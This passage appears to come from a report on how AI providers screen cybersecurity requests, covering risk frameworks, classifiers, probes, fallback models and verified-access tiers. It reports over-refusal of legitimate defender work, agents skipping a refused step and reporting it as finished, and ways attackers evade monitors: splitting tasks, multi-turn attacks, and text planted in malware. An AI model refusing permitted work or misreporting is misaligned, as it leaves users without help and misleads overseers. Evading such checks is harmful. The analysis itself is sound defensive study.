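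Linder and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI security company Irregular, tried to make that estimate more systematic. Security experts wrote a collection of harmless, dual-use and malicious requests and labelled them while ignoring the stated purpose. They then looked for pairs of requests that had the same labels but seemed to deserve different treatment, and revised the labels until they found no more obvious pairs. They ended up with five dimensions:

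- Offensive action contribution is the share of an attack that the answer would complete, from almost nothing to nearly all of it.
- Offensive risk is how much harm the attack could do, considering for example how far it could spread, whether the victim could recover, and how likely anyone would be to detect it.
- Technical complexity is the expertise shown in the answer, from a non-expert's to that of a specialist with more than ten years' experience.
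- Defensive benefit is how much the answer could improve somebody's security.
- Expected frequency for legitimate users is how often defenders make such requests.

The paper illustrates degrees of contribution with a series of requests about the same program. Checking it for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack, and looking for common security flaws contributes a little. Writing an exploit for those flaws contributes meaningfully. If the model also finds targets and runs the exploit against them, it has carried out nearly the whole attack.

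Linder and colleagues use the dimensions to weigh "offensive utility" against defensive value. Offensive utility depends on how much an answer raises an attacker's chance of success and how much harm a successful attack would do. Contribution and complexity together determine the increase in the chance of success, because help with an easy task adds little to what the attacker could already do. Defensive value depends mainly on benefit and frequency, but also on complexity, since an expert-level answer lets less experienced defenders do things they otherwise couldn't. High complexity therefore makes it more important to decide correctly, but doesn't show whether to refuse.

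The framework also distinguishes requests that older classifications of attack techniques group together. Linder and colleagues compare two requests for ways to make a program start automatically, one on Windows and the other on network equipment, which three established classifications treat identically. Ordinary Windows applications often start automatically, but the request about network equipment has fewer legitimate uses, needs more skill and concerns a device on which malware is harder to detect.

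A provider still has to choose its own cut-offs. The paper gives three example policies. The strictest allows a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. It would refuse to help an administrator secure the settings that direct traffic to a website, because the experts rated that task as medium risk. Taken literally, it would also refuse to convert a folder of photographs, which the paper rates as having negligible defensive benefit, so a provider would first need to separate security requests from everything else. Linder and colleagues say this policy is too restrictive. Their most permissive example is too lax, because it would allow a request to switch off security alerts for certain outgoing traffic, which could help someone steal data.

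The labels are a bigger difficulty. Experts assigned them by hand, but a provider would need to automate this for millions of requests. The experts sometimes disagreed, for example about how much experience one data-extraction task required. Their estimates of frequency depended so much on where they had worked that Linder and colleagues recommend using real traffic data instead.

The framework also doesn't measure how often attackers make a given request, although the paper suggests adding such a measure. Suppose a model receives 10,000 requests of one kind in a year. Each legitimate request saves a defender $20 of work, and each malicious one causes $50,000 of damage on average. If ten requests are malicious, allowing all 10,000 produces about $200,000 of benefit and $500,000 of damage. If only one is malicious, the benefit is about the same and the damage falls to $50,000. A provider should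 probably refuse such requests in the first case and allow them in the second, but all five of the framework's labels could be the same in both cases.

Another weakness is that the framework assesses each request separately. Attackers can divide an operation into tasks that each contribute very little, as happened in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Linder and colleagues discuss that campaign and call their approach "necessary but not sufficient". They recommend combining it with systems that analyze many requests together.

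The paper shows that experts can use the framework to give consistent reasons for a decision, which is useful when people are arguing over a policy. The study did not train a model to follow the framework and measure the results, so it provides no evidence about how much malware the framework would stop or how many wrongful refusals it would prevent.

### Three requests about ransomware

The differences between the three grounds are easier to see with the student, the hospital and the criminal. Using the paper's scales, one could reasonably label their requests like this:

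| Dimension | Explain how ransomware works | Analyse a captured sample | Write working ransomware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | Almost none | Minimal | Nearly complete |
| Offensive risk | Negligible | Low | High |
| Technical complexity | Non-expert | 3–10 years' experience | 3–10 years' experience |
| Defensive benefit | Moderate | Significant | Negligible |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | Quite common | Quite common | Extremely rare |

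The explanation is an easy case because encyclopedias and textbooks already contain it. Asking for identification would inconvenience students without keeping the information from criminals. Anthropic's July list treats general descriptions and education as benign. Stated intent matters only if the user volunteers a plan to attack someone, which is a good reason for the model to stop helping even with harmless questions.

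The three grounds differ most for the captured sample. The hospital's team would say it is responding to an attack, but a criminal who wanted to learn from a rival's program could say the same. Identity helps a lot, because a provider can check that the hospital exists and that the person works there. Content helps too, if the provider considers exactly what the user wants. A description of what the sample does and how to recognise it on other computers mostly benefits defenders, but a cleaned-up, working copy of its code would contribute much more to a new attack, and the labels in the table would no longer fit.

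Small changes in the labels can also change the decision. The strictest example policy allows the analysis at low risk and refuses it at medium risk. Two competent experts could easily disagree by that much, and a real hospital could then be unable to get help during an attack.

For the working ransomware, content alone justifies a refusal. A penetration tester could have an honest reason for asking, such as a drill to see whether backups work, but such requests are rare, and a working program could do great damage if it leaked or if the tester was lying. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* gave ransomware code as an example of something that stayed blocked even for users in the company's verification programme.

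### How the line moved during 2026

The hospital's request is also the one on which Anthropic has changed its published position. In July Anthropic listed malware reverse engineering (taking a malicious program apart to learn what it does) as benign, and Fable 5's classifiers were not supposed to block it. Anthropic's page for Opus and Sonnet at the time didn't mention malware analysis, so an analyst reading both had little reason to think the work required verification.

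In October Anthropic reorganised its verification programme into three access tiers. Anthropic wrote on the programme's help page that month that its classifiers might interrupt "malware analysis or exploit validation" on the generally available models, and told professionals whose work was blocked to apply. A later version of the page, which also covers Claude Mythos 5.2, lists malware analysis and incident response among the uses of Defense Access, the tier with the lightest requirements. Incident response had also been on the benign list in July.

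The more likely explanation is that Anthropic still considers malware analysis legitimate but can't keep its classifiers from interrupting it, although it may now consider the work more dangerous than it did in July. Anthropic already warned in the July list that the safety margin would catch some benign requests, and the October wording, "may be interrupted", implies that this happens only some of the time. Malware analysis is also a slightly broader term than reverse engineering, and the new tiers cover Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, whereas the July list was written for Fable 5. The help page doesn't mention the July categories or explain the difference.

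Anthropic's general descriptions of its safeguards also became stricter. In July it wrote that it did not intend to block all cybersecurity work on Fable 5. On 21 August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) described Fable 5 as a broad release that blocked dual-use cyber work. By 6 October, its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) said the safeguards on its generally available models, including Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, blocked "most cyber work". The classifiers may have become stricter over those months, or the company may have become blunter about how much they block.

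The rules on ransomware, by contrast, may have loosened. The current help page bans extortion and the mass destruction of data at every tier, but it no longer mentions ransomware code. A higher tier for organisations covers imitating attackers and developing offensive tools with authorisation. It is therefore unclear whether a verified team could now build a controlled imitation of ransomware for a drill. The *Usage Policy* doesn't settle the question either, because it bans creating ransomware but exempts authorised testing.

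The policy also differs between models released in the same year. SecurityWeek reported in July that Anthropic expected the classifiers on Opus 5 to intervene about 85% less often than those on Fable 5. The Opus 5 classifiers let the model look for flaws in source code but not in compiled programs. Malware analysts usually work with compiled programs, so this rule could hinder them even though it is aimed at people looking for flaws to exploit.

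Some of the movement is deliberate. The July list treats finding a vulnerability as high-risk if other widely available models can't easily find it, and low-risk if they can. This follows from judging a request by its uplift, since blocking one model achieves little when several others will do the same job. A competitor's new release can therefore move a task from one category to the other even if Anthropic's own model hasn't changed.

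Frequent changes are reasonable while providers are still learning what their classifiers get wrong, but they cause problems for people who depend on the models. A hospital that plans to use Claude on captured malware should check the current rules for the exact model it uses and get verified in advance, so that it doesn't discover during a ransomware attack that the model won't help.

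## Screening prompts and outputs while the model runs

Suppose an analyst at the hospital finds a suspicious script on an infected computer, gives it to a hosted model and asks what the script does. The request usually has to get past three safeguards: the model's training to refuse some requests, a classifier that checks the prompt, and a classifier (sometimes the same one) that checks the answer while the model is writing it. The analyst then gets an ordinary answer, an answer that the provider has steered with extra instructions, an answer from a less capable model, or no answer.

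The checks have to use little computing power, because they run on every user's requests and very few of those involve malware. Anthropic wrote in August 2025 that its classifiers had to process trillions of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes.

### Refusal training

Refusal training changes the model itself. The provider collects prompts, uses its policy to decide which ones the model should refuse, and rewards the model during training for refusing those and answering the others. If the model gives harmful answers in later tests, the provider can adjust the rewards and train it again.

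A refusal takes almost no extra computation, because the model generates it like any other answer. The model can also apply everything it has learned about programming, so it may recognise a malicious script that a small classifier would miss.

Refusal training teaches a model from examples, and the model can get unfamiliar requests wrong. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, concludes that current training methods are not robust enough to be the only defence. GPT-6 Astra's remaining failures in OpenAI's jailbreak tests also support this conclusion. Fixing refusal training also means changing the model, whereas a provider can replace a separate classifier without doing so.

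### Keyword rules and text classifiers

The simplest detector searches a prompt for words on a list. It takes very little compute, and anyone can see why it flagged something. But it works badly for security because attackers and defenders use the same words. Kramár and colleagues included this harmless question in their tests: "Explain how the 2017 Equifax breach exploited the Apache Struts vulnerability". A rule that looked for "breach" or "exploit" would flag this history question and miss any malicious request that contained neither word.

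A topic filter is a little more sophisticated. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI used a fast classifier to find conversations about biology and ran a more expensive check only on those. This saves a lot of money when the dangerous topic is rare. It would save much less for malware, because the filter would have to pass on conversations about programming, which is one of the main uses of these models.

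A text classifier is a separate language model, usually a small one, that reads the text and returns a score. The provider chooses a threshold and flags any text that scores above it. The classifier can be a general model given written instructions or a model trained on labelled examples.

Anthropic researchers took the second approach in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They wrote lists of harmful and harmless topics and had models generate training examples from them. Including the harmless list improved robustness against jailbreaks by more than 40%, probably because the researchers set the classifier's threshold so that it flagged only a small, fixed share of harmless requests. A classifier that recognises harmless requests more reliably can be stricter with the rest and still stay within that limit.

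The 2025 system added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, redesigned it. The old system used one classifier to check the prompt and another to check the answer alone. But an answer such as "yes, that will work if you run it as an administrator" can't be judged without the question. The new exchange classifier first checks the prompt, then checks the answer together with the prompt, in batches, as the model writes. Testers found serious failures about half as often per attempt as with the old design, but the new system cost 50% more to run.

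To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues put a classifier that used less compute in front of the better one. It checked all traffic and passed about 10% to the better classifier, which made the decision. The first classifier could be oversensitive because a false alarm only caused a second check. Together with other improvements, this cut the exchange classifier's compute use by a factor of 5.4.

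The tests of all these systems used questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The results are good evidence about the design and its drawbacks, but they don't show how much malware the systems would catch.

### Probes

A probe is a very small classifier that reads the model's activations instead of the text. Activations are the numbers that a language model computes internally for each token on the way to its answer. They carry information about what the text means, and a probe learns which patterns tend to accompany harmful requests. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies the activations by learned weights and averages the results over the whole prompt:

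score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

Here n is the number of tokens, xⱼ is the list of activations for token j, and w is the list of weights.

The model already computes its activations, so the probe adds very little work. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized Google model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. The main practical restriction is that whoever builds the probe needs access to the model's internals, so the hospital could build one for an open-weight model on its own computers but not for a commercial model it rents.

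Probes can also check an answer while the model writes it, but training them to do this is awkward. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token. If two answers start with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns dangerous, ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% for that paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave the most weight in training to the tokens with the highest harm scores, which let the probe score the shared opening as harmless. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word could not stop an answer.

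In the final system, a probe checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a text classifier. The final score is a weighted combination of the probe's score (0.55) and the classifier's (0.45). The pair worked better than two text classifiers, apparently because a probe and a text classifier make less similar mistakes.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of it, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%. The system used about a fortieth of the compute that the exchange classifier needed.

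The flag rate improved less than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the older design flagged only 0.073% of production traffic, and the cascade without a probe flagged 0.036%. The probe's main benefits were less computation and better resistance to jailbreaks, rather than fewer wrongful refusals.

### Google's study of probes for cyber misuse

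Kramár and colleagues tested probes for detecting cyber misuse. They trained the probes on activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and measured how often the probes flagged harmless prompts and how often they missed attacks.

The harmless prompts included ordinary coding and chat requests, as well as "hard negatives", which are legitimate security questions that resemble attacks. Security experts selected and labelled the hard negatives and the short attack prompts. Other tests used conversations that became malicious over several turns, and very long prompts full of program code, some about a million tokens long. Only one probe in the main comparison was trained on long prompts, so the long tests measured whether the others could handle prompts longer than those in their training data.

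The threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. Kramár and colleagues gave a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 to missed attacks and 2 to false alarms on hard negatives (harmless prompts that resemble attacks). One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts therefore counted as much as ten extra points of missed attacks. Accepting more missed attacks to avoid false alarms makes sense when nearly all traffic is harmless.

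The table shows some results for two older kinds of probe, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further work, and Gemini 2.5 Flash instructed to act as a classifier.

| Detector | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Short hard negatives flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1.1% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
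| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10.1% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% |

The linear probe failed on long prompts because it averages the scores of all the tokens. Suppose 50 tokens each score 10 and the rest score 0. The average is 1 in a prompt of 500 tokens, but 0.001 in a prompt of 500,000. An attention probe gives some tokens more weight than others, which helps with short prompts, but the signal still gets diluted in long ones.

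The selected probe computes a weighted average for every run of ten tokens and takes the highest as its score, so harmless text elsewhere can't lower it. Taking a maximum can cause false alarms on longer prompts, which have more places where a harmless passage might score high by accident. Another probe that used a maximum flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts, while the selected probe flagged 1.2%.

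Kramár and colleagues also trained an attention probe on long prompts. It had a slightly lower weighted error than the selected probe (2.38% against 2.64%), but training took 22 times the resources because the activations did not fit into the processors' memory. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to rewrite and improve programs, tried about 2,500 probe designs and found one with an error of 2.53% that was trained only on short prompts.

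One version of the probe had a weighted error of 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This contradicts a statement in the paper that this version outperforms all the language models, though the uncertainties are large enough that the ranking may not mean much. The difference in cost is much clearer, since the probes were more than 10,000 times cheaper to run.

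A provider can also combine a probe with a language model. In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested, the probe alone classifies cases where its score is very low or very high, and a language model classifies the rest. A cascade with Flash had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars again overlap. Even if the cascade were only as accurate as Flash, that saving would be very valuable to a provider with millions of users.

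A weighted error of two or three percent can give a misleading impression of safety. The selected probe missed about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks and 42% of the attacks generated by an automated red-teaming system. Flash missed 21% of the red-teaming system's attacks. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

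By January 2026, Google had used these findings to put probes into public versions of Gemini. The study covers only prompts, so it doesn't show how well such probes would work on answers.

### Steering, blocking and fallback models

One mild response to a flagged request is steering, which Anthropic described in August 2025. If a classifier detects that a user may be trying to create malware, Anthropic can automatically add instructions to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with the conversation. The model could then, for example, explain what the analyst's script does without repairing it. Steering does little damage if the flag was wrong, but it works only if the model follows the added instructions.

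Blocking a request is more reliable but annoys users more. A fallback model is a compromise in which the user still gets an answer, but from a model with less dangerous skills. Anthropic used this approach for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the fallback for cybersecurity.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* describes how classifiers check every request to Fable 5 and 5.1, including everything the model reads, such as files, search results and stored memories, as well as the user's message. In malware analysis, a captured script could therefore trigger a block even if the analyst's question is innocent.

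A block can come before or during an answer. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 then receives the same request, and the user sees a notice and a label showing which model answered. The conversation stays with Opus unless the user switches back, and even then it may return to Opus if it still contains the flagged request. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a block pauses the conversation.

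Companies that build products on Fable have to set up the fallback themselves. If the hospital's security software uses Fable through Anthropic's programming interface and nobody has configured a fallback, the analyst gets no answer from either model.

Anthropic charges for requests that it blocks before any output if the reason is biology, distillation or the development of advanced language models. It says this is because its false positive rates were lowest in these categories as of September 2026. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at that stage. The cybersecurity classifiers therefore wrongly flag harmless requests more often than the classifiers for those three categories do.

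How much switching to a fallback model protects people depends on what that model can do. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic’s new model is Mythos on a leash*, Opus 4.8 scored about 5 out of 16 on a test of writing exploits, while Claude Mythos Preview scored nearly 10. But without safeguards, Opus 4.8 could still reproduce nearly 80% of known flaws in real open-source software from a general description. Its safeguards cut this to 1%.

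Writing conventional ransomware takes less skill than exploiting a browser, so moving the request to Opus would achieve little if Opus then wrote the program. For ordinary malware, most of the protection must come from the fallback model's own refusals and classifiers. Switching models is more useful against attacks that only the strongest models can carry out.

OpenAI expected its earlier switch from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2 to affect only a very small portion of traffic. At first, its checks often applied to whole accounts, but it planned to check individual requests instead in most cases. Checking individual requests is fairer to someone with one suspicious-looking task, but it uses less of the information in the account's history.

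OpenAI was also slower to tell users when they had been switched to another model. At first, only a test version of its command-line tool notified them, although the API logs showed which model had answered. A developer without that information could easily have concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex was worse than advertised.

### The safety margin and its cost

A provider can miss fewer attacks by lowering the classifier's threshold, but this also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately creates its safety margin this way, so that a request "has to look very clearly safe" to get through.

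The margin also limits the damage from small failures. If someone gets slightly past the classifier, the output they get is probably still harmless, because the boundary lies some distance from the requests that Anthropic is worried about. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch. It accepted that this would frustrate users, because the alternative was to withhold the model's other abilities from the public for longer.

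At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes triggers for biology, chemistry and distillation as well as cybersecurity. It is also a share of sessions, each of which can contain many requests, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% of traffic in the study by Cunningham and colleagues.

Individual users' experiences can differ widely from the average. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how independent testers struggled to evaluate Fable 5 because it kept refusing prompts or handing them to Opus. On one coding benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%. Depending on the project, a programmer may trigger the safeguards on almost every request, while someone who uses Fable to plan holidays may never encounter them. In late June Anthropic added a classifier that flagged harmless coding requests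 even more often.

Even an accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. In a hypothetical example, a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are malicious, and a classifier flags 95% of the malicious requests and 1% of the rest. It would flag 950 malicious requests and 9,990 harmless ones.

- It correctly flags 950 malicious requests.
- It wrongly flags 1% of 999,000 harmless requests, which is 9,990.
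- Of the 10,940 flags, 950 are right, or 8.7%.

If the provider makes the classifier stricter, so that it catches 99% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, it correctly flags 990 requests and wrongly flags 49,950. Only 1.9% of its flags are right. Compared with the earlier setting, it stops 40 more malicious requests and blocks 39,960 more harmless ones, or 999 for each additional malicious request stopped.

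Whether the wider margin is worthwhile depends on how much harm one malicious request could do and what happens to people who are wrongly flagged. A provider might reasonably accept it if those people get a slightly weaker answer from Opus, but it would be indefensible if they lost their accounts.

A second check improves these numbers considerably. Suppose the provider keeps the wide margin but sends all 50,940 flagged requests to a better, more expensive classifier, which confirms 95% of the malicious ones and 5% of the harmless ones. About 940 malicious requests and 2,500 harmless ones remain blocked, so 27% of the final flags are right. The system catches nearly as many attacks as the original classifier did, with a quarter of the false alarms, and the second classifier runs on only about 5% of the traffic.

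A developer can also apply the wide margin only to some users. In September 2026, OpenAI made GPT-6 Astra refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from accounts the company considers high-risk. Unlike the switch from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, this changes how the strong model itself responds.

The same invented numbers show why this can work. Suppose 10,000 of the million requests come from flagged users, and these include half the malicious requests. If the provider applies the wide margin to these users and the narrow one to everyone else, it catches 970 malicious requests instead of 950 and wrongly flags 380 more harmless ones. That is 19 more harmless requests flagged for each additional malicious one caught, compared with 999 when the wide margin applies to everyone.

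The benefit depends on flagging the right people. An attacker with a new account has no history to judge, and a malware analyst may look suspicious because of their work.

A provider can also improve the classifier so that it better separates harmless requests from harmful ones. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic reduced Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 but continued to block dual-use work such as virology. The reduction in cybersecurity blocks came later. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2 had about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's early testing in November. Opus 4.8 was still the fallback.

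Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as before. If so, the classifiers must have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, because narrowing the safety margin alone would let more attacks through. A lower block rate isn't enough to show that they have improved, since a classifier that misses more attacks also blocks fewer requests.

### Why code is hard to screen

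Code is harder to screen than many other dangerous subjects because the same code can serve legitimate and harmful purposes. A program that encrypts every file in a folder could protect a company's backups or hold them to ransom, depending on who keeps the key, and the code may not show which use is intended. Kramár and colleagues add that harmful prompts look somewhat like ordinary programming requests, which are far more common.

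The error rates differ in the direction one would expect. The selected probe in their study flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts, fourteen times the share of traffic that Cunningham and colleagues' system flagged for weapons. The comparison is only rough because the two studies used different models, data and thresholds.

Attackers can divide a task into harmless-looking parts. They may ask for a function that lists files, then one that sends data over a network, and then help with an error message. Ordinary programmers make similar requests, so a classifier that judges one message at a time can't distinguish a legitimate project from one whose parts add up to malware.

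Some screening systems judge more than one message at a time. Exchange classifiers assess a prompt and its answer together. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June to cover whole conversations. After each of Claude's replies, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation so far. Claude reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it could cause, whether Claude refused and how urgently a person should look at it, and explains the assessment in one sentence.

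This takes little extra compute because the model's intermediate results from processing the conversation are still in memory. The model only has to process the short instruction and generate a few more tokens.

On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. Zhang and colleagues report that it has also revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. This discovery is probably the best argument for self-assessment, because the 78% measures agreement with another classifier and leaves out malicious conversations that both miss.

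A false positive rate of 1% still means up to 10,000 wrongly flagged conversations in every million, so reviewers need the priority score to decide which flagged conversations to read. Because the assessment comes after the reply, it can help Anthropic investigate a user and improve its other classifiers, but it can't take back code the user has already received. A prompt that disguises a task's purpose may also cause the model to assess the conversation wrongly.

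Zhang and colleagues expect the method to improve as models do, because the model that had the conversation also judges it. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* argues more generally that detecting misuse is itself a capability, so more powerful models should be better at it. Google's results only partly support this. Gemini 2.5 Flash made far fewer weighted errors than the smaller Flash Lite, but the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better than Flash.

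Judging whole conversations does not help when someone spreads a task over several of them. To detect this, the provider has to keep the data long enough to compare requests. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began to require 30 days of storage for all traffic on its Mythos-class models, partly to detect attacks spread across many requests. Some business customers don't want a provider to keep their conversations at all. In November 2026, Anthropic opened a public test of a system for these customers. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the system looks for misuse spread across many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud.

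## Giving verified defenders fuller access

If a hospital's analyst and a criminal paste the same malicious script into a model and ask how it works, no classifier can tell them apart from the text. If the provider blocks both, the criminal can switch to an open-weight model, but the analyst may lose a useful tool during an attack. Verified access is meant to solve this problem by having the provider check who users are and what they want the model for, then apply fewer restrictions to those it verifies.

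### How often models refuse defenders

The most detailed figures come from *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, March 2026), a paper by researchers at the AI company Scale AI. It analysed 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers, so all the requests were for legitimate work. The paper looked at single requests and answers from three models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B.

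A program searched the answers for phrases typical of refusals. It counted flat refusals, refusals with an explanation or a suggestion to consult a professional, and advice too vague to use. By this broad definition, the models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%.

The rates varied much more between tasks. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening, which means changing a computer's settings to make it harder to attack. They refused 34.3% of requests about malware analysis, 22.7% about assessing vulnerabilities and 18.9% about responding to incidents, but none about reading logs. It is odd that they refused system hardening most often, since attackers have little use for it.

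Requests that contained security-sensitive words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for the rest. The requests with these words may also have asked for riskier things, because Campbell and colleagues sorted the students' own requests by keyword instead of writing a neutrally worded version of each one. They nevertheless describe the two groups as equivalent in meaning.

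The words also explain fewer of the refusals than the ratio suggests. If a share *p* of the requests contained them, the overall rate is:

0.305*p* + 0.112(1 − *p*) = 0.122

This gives a *p* of about 5%, or roughly 120 requests, of which the models refused fewer than 40. Around 250 of the 291 refusals therefore had nothing to do with the listed words. This fits another result in the study, which scored predictors of refusal by how often they ranked a refused request above an answered one. Keywords and claims of authorisation together scored only 0.572, where guessing would score 0.5. A predictor based on the meaning of the whole request scored 0.827. The models seem to have refused requests that resembled attacks in general, and a student could not have avoided this just by leaving out a few words.

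Saying that the work was authorised increased refusals. Students who said they were defenders or taking part in a sanctioned competition were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for the others. When the researchers rewrote the refused requests without these statements, the refusal rate for the same set of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence than the first comparison because the tasks stayed the same, although a second attempt might sometimes succeed even without the rewriting. Requests with both a sensitive word and a claim of authorisation had the highest refusal rate in the study, 50%, but the published percentages imply that there were only about ten of them.

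Campbell and colleagues suggest two explanations. The claim may signal that a request is sensitive, or the model may have learned that attackers often make such claims falsely. A model should not relax its rules because of a sentence that anybody can type, but it is perverse that honest defenders got less help when they explained themselves. This could be a bigger problem for AI agents, whose operators usually describe the agent's role in its standing instructions. After a refusal, an agent may skip the step and report that it has finished, whereas a person can rephrase the question.

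All three models date from 2024, so these percentages don't describe the models on sale in December 2026. Newer models also have separate classifiers, which the study did not set out to measure. The evidence from 2026 is less systematic, but it suggests the problem has continued. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were getting high refusal rates across the leading models. Even researchers whom OpenAI had approved to use GPT-5.5-Cyber, a special security model, complained of persistent refusals. The security company ESET reported in September that text planted in malware can make an AI analysis tool refuse to examine it.

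### OpenAI's programme

OpenAI began piloting Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Individuals who passed an automated identity check met fewer obstacles in security work. Teams that needed more permissive models could express interest in an invitation-only programme. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in usage credits for defenders.

In April OpenAI began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced further tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves. The highest tiers included access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security requests. It could examine compiled programs for signs of malware without their source code. Because the model was more permissive, OpenAI first gave it to a limited group of vetted security companies, organisations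 and researchers. Government evaluators at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute also received it to test its skills and safeguards. A limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced the present two-tier structure on 10 August. Daybreak Blue is for most defenders, including malware analysts and incident responders. It removes the outer safeguards, such as classifiers, from general models. Daybreak Red is for people who attack systems with permission or build exploits to confirm that a flaw is real. It gives them specially trained models, at that time GPT-5.6-Cyber.

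Red needs specially trained models because an ordinary one still refuses some requests with the classifiers gone. OpenAI measured the difference with a set of advanced requests, such as getting around a login or combining several exploits:

| Model and access | Share of advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
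| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue made almost no difference for these requests because the model itself refused nearly all of them. The test is weak evidence about malware analysis, which OpenAI designed Blue for. It also measures only whether a model responds, not the quality of the response. In another OpenAI test, which asked models to find and report software flaws, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol, possibly because its reports were shorter. Defenders who can do their work with Blue may therefore gain little from further access.

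OpenAI quotes the chief technology officer of SpecterOps, a security company with early access, who said that GPT-5.6-Cyber needed less than a day for tasks that earlier models had failed to complete over several weeks. This testimonial, which OpenAI chose to publish, makes the benefit to specialists plausible but can't show how much the average approved team gains.

On 5 November OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber for a limited number of Red customers. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026), the company added identity and account security requirements, increased monitoring, and had the model check in with OpenAI more often when someone requests a high-risk action.

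By late November each tier unlocked different models, as OpenAI explains on a help page:

| Model | With Daybreak Blue | With Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Ordinary safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Ordinary safeguards | Fewer refusals |
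| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

A hospital with only Blue access can therefore use GPT-6 Sol on captured malware with fewer interruptions, but it faces the same safeguards as everyone else when it uses GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI is more cautious with its stronger models, which is consistent with its use of capability thresholds.

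After approval, an administrator still has to enable access for particular people or projects. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the user then has to switch it on for a request. It is off by default. This is mildly inconvenient but sensible, because most of a security team's requests have nothing to do with attacks and can keep the ordinary safeguards.

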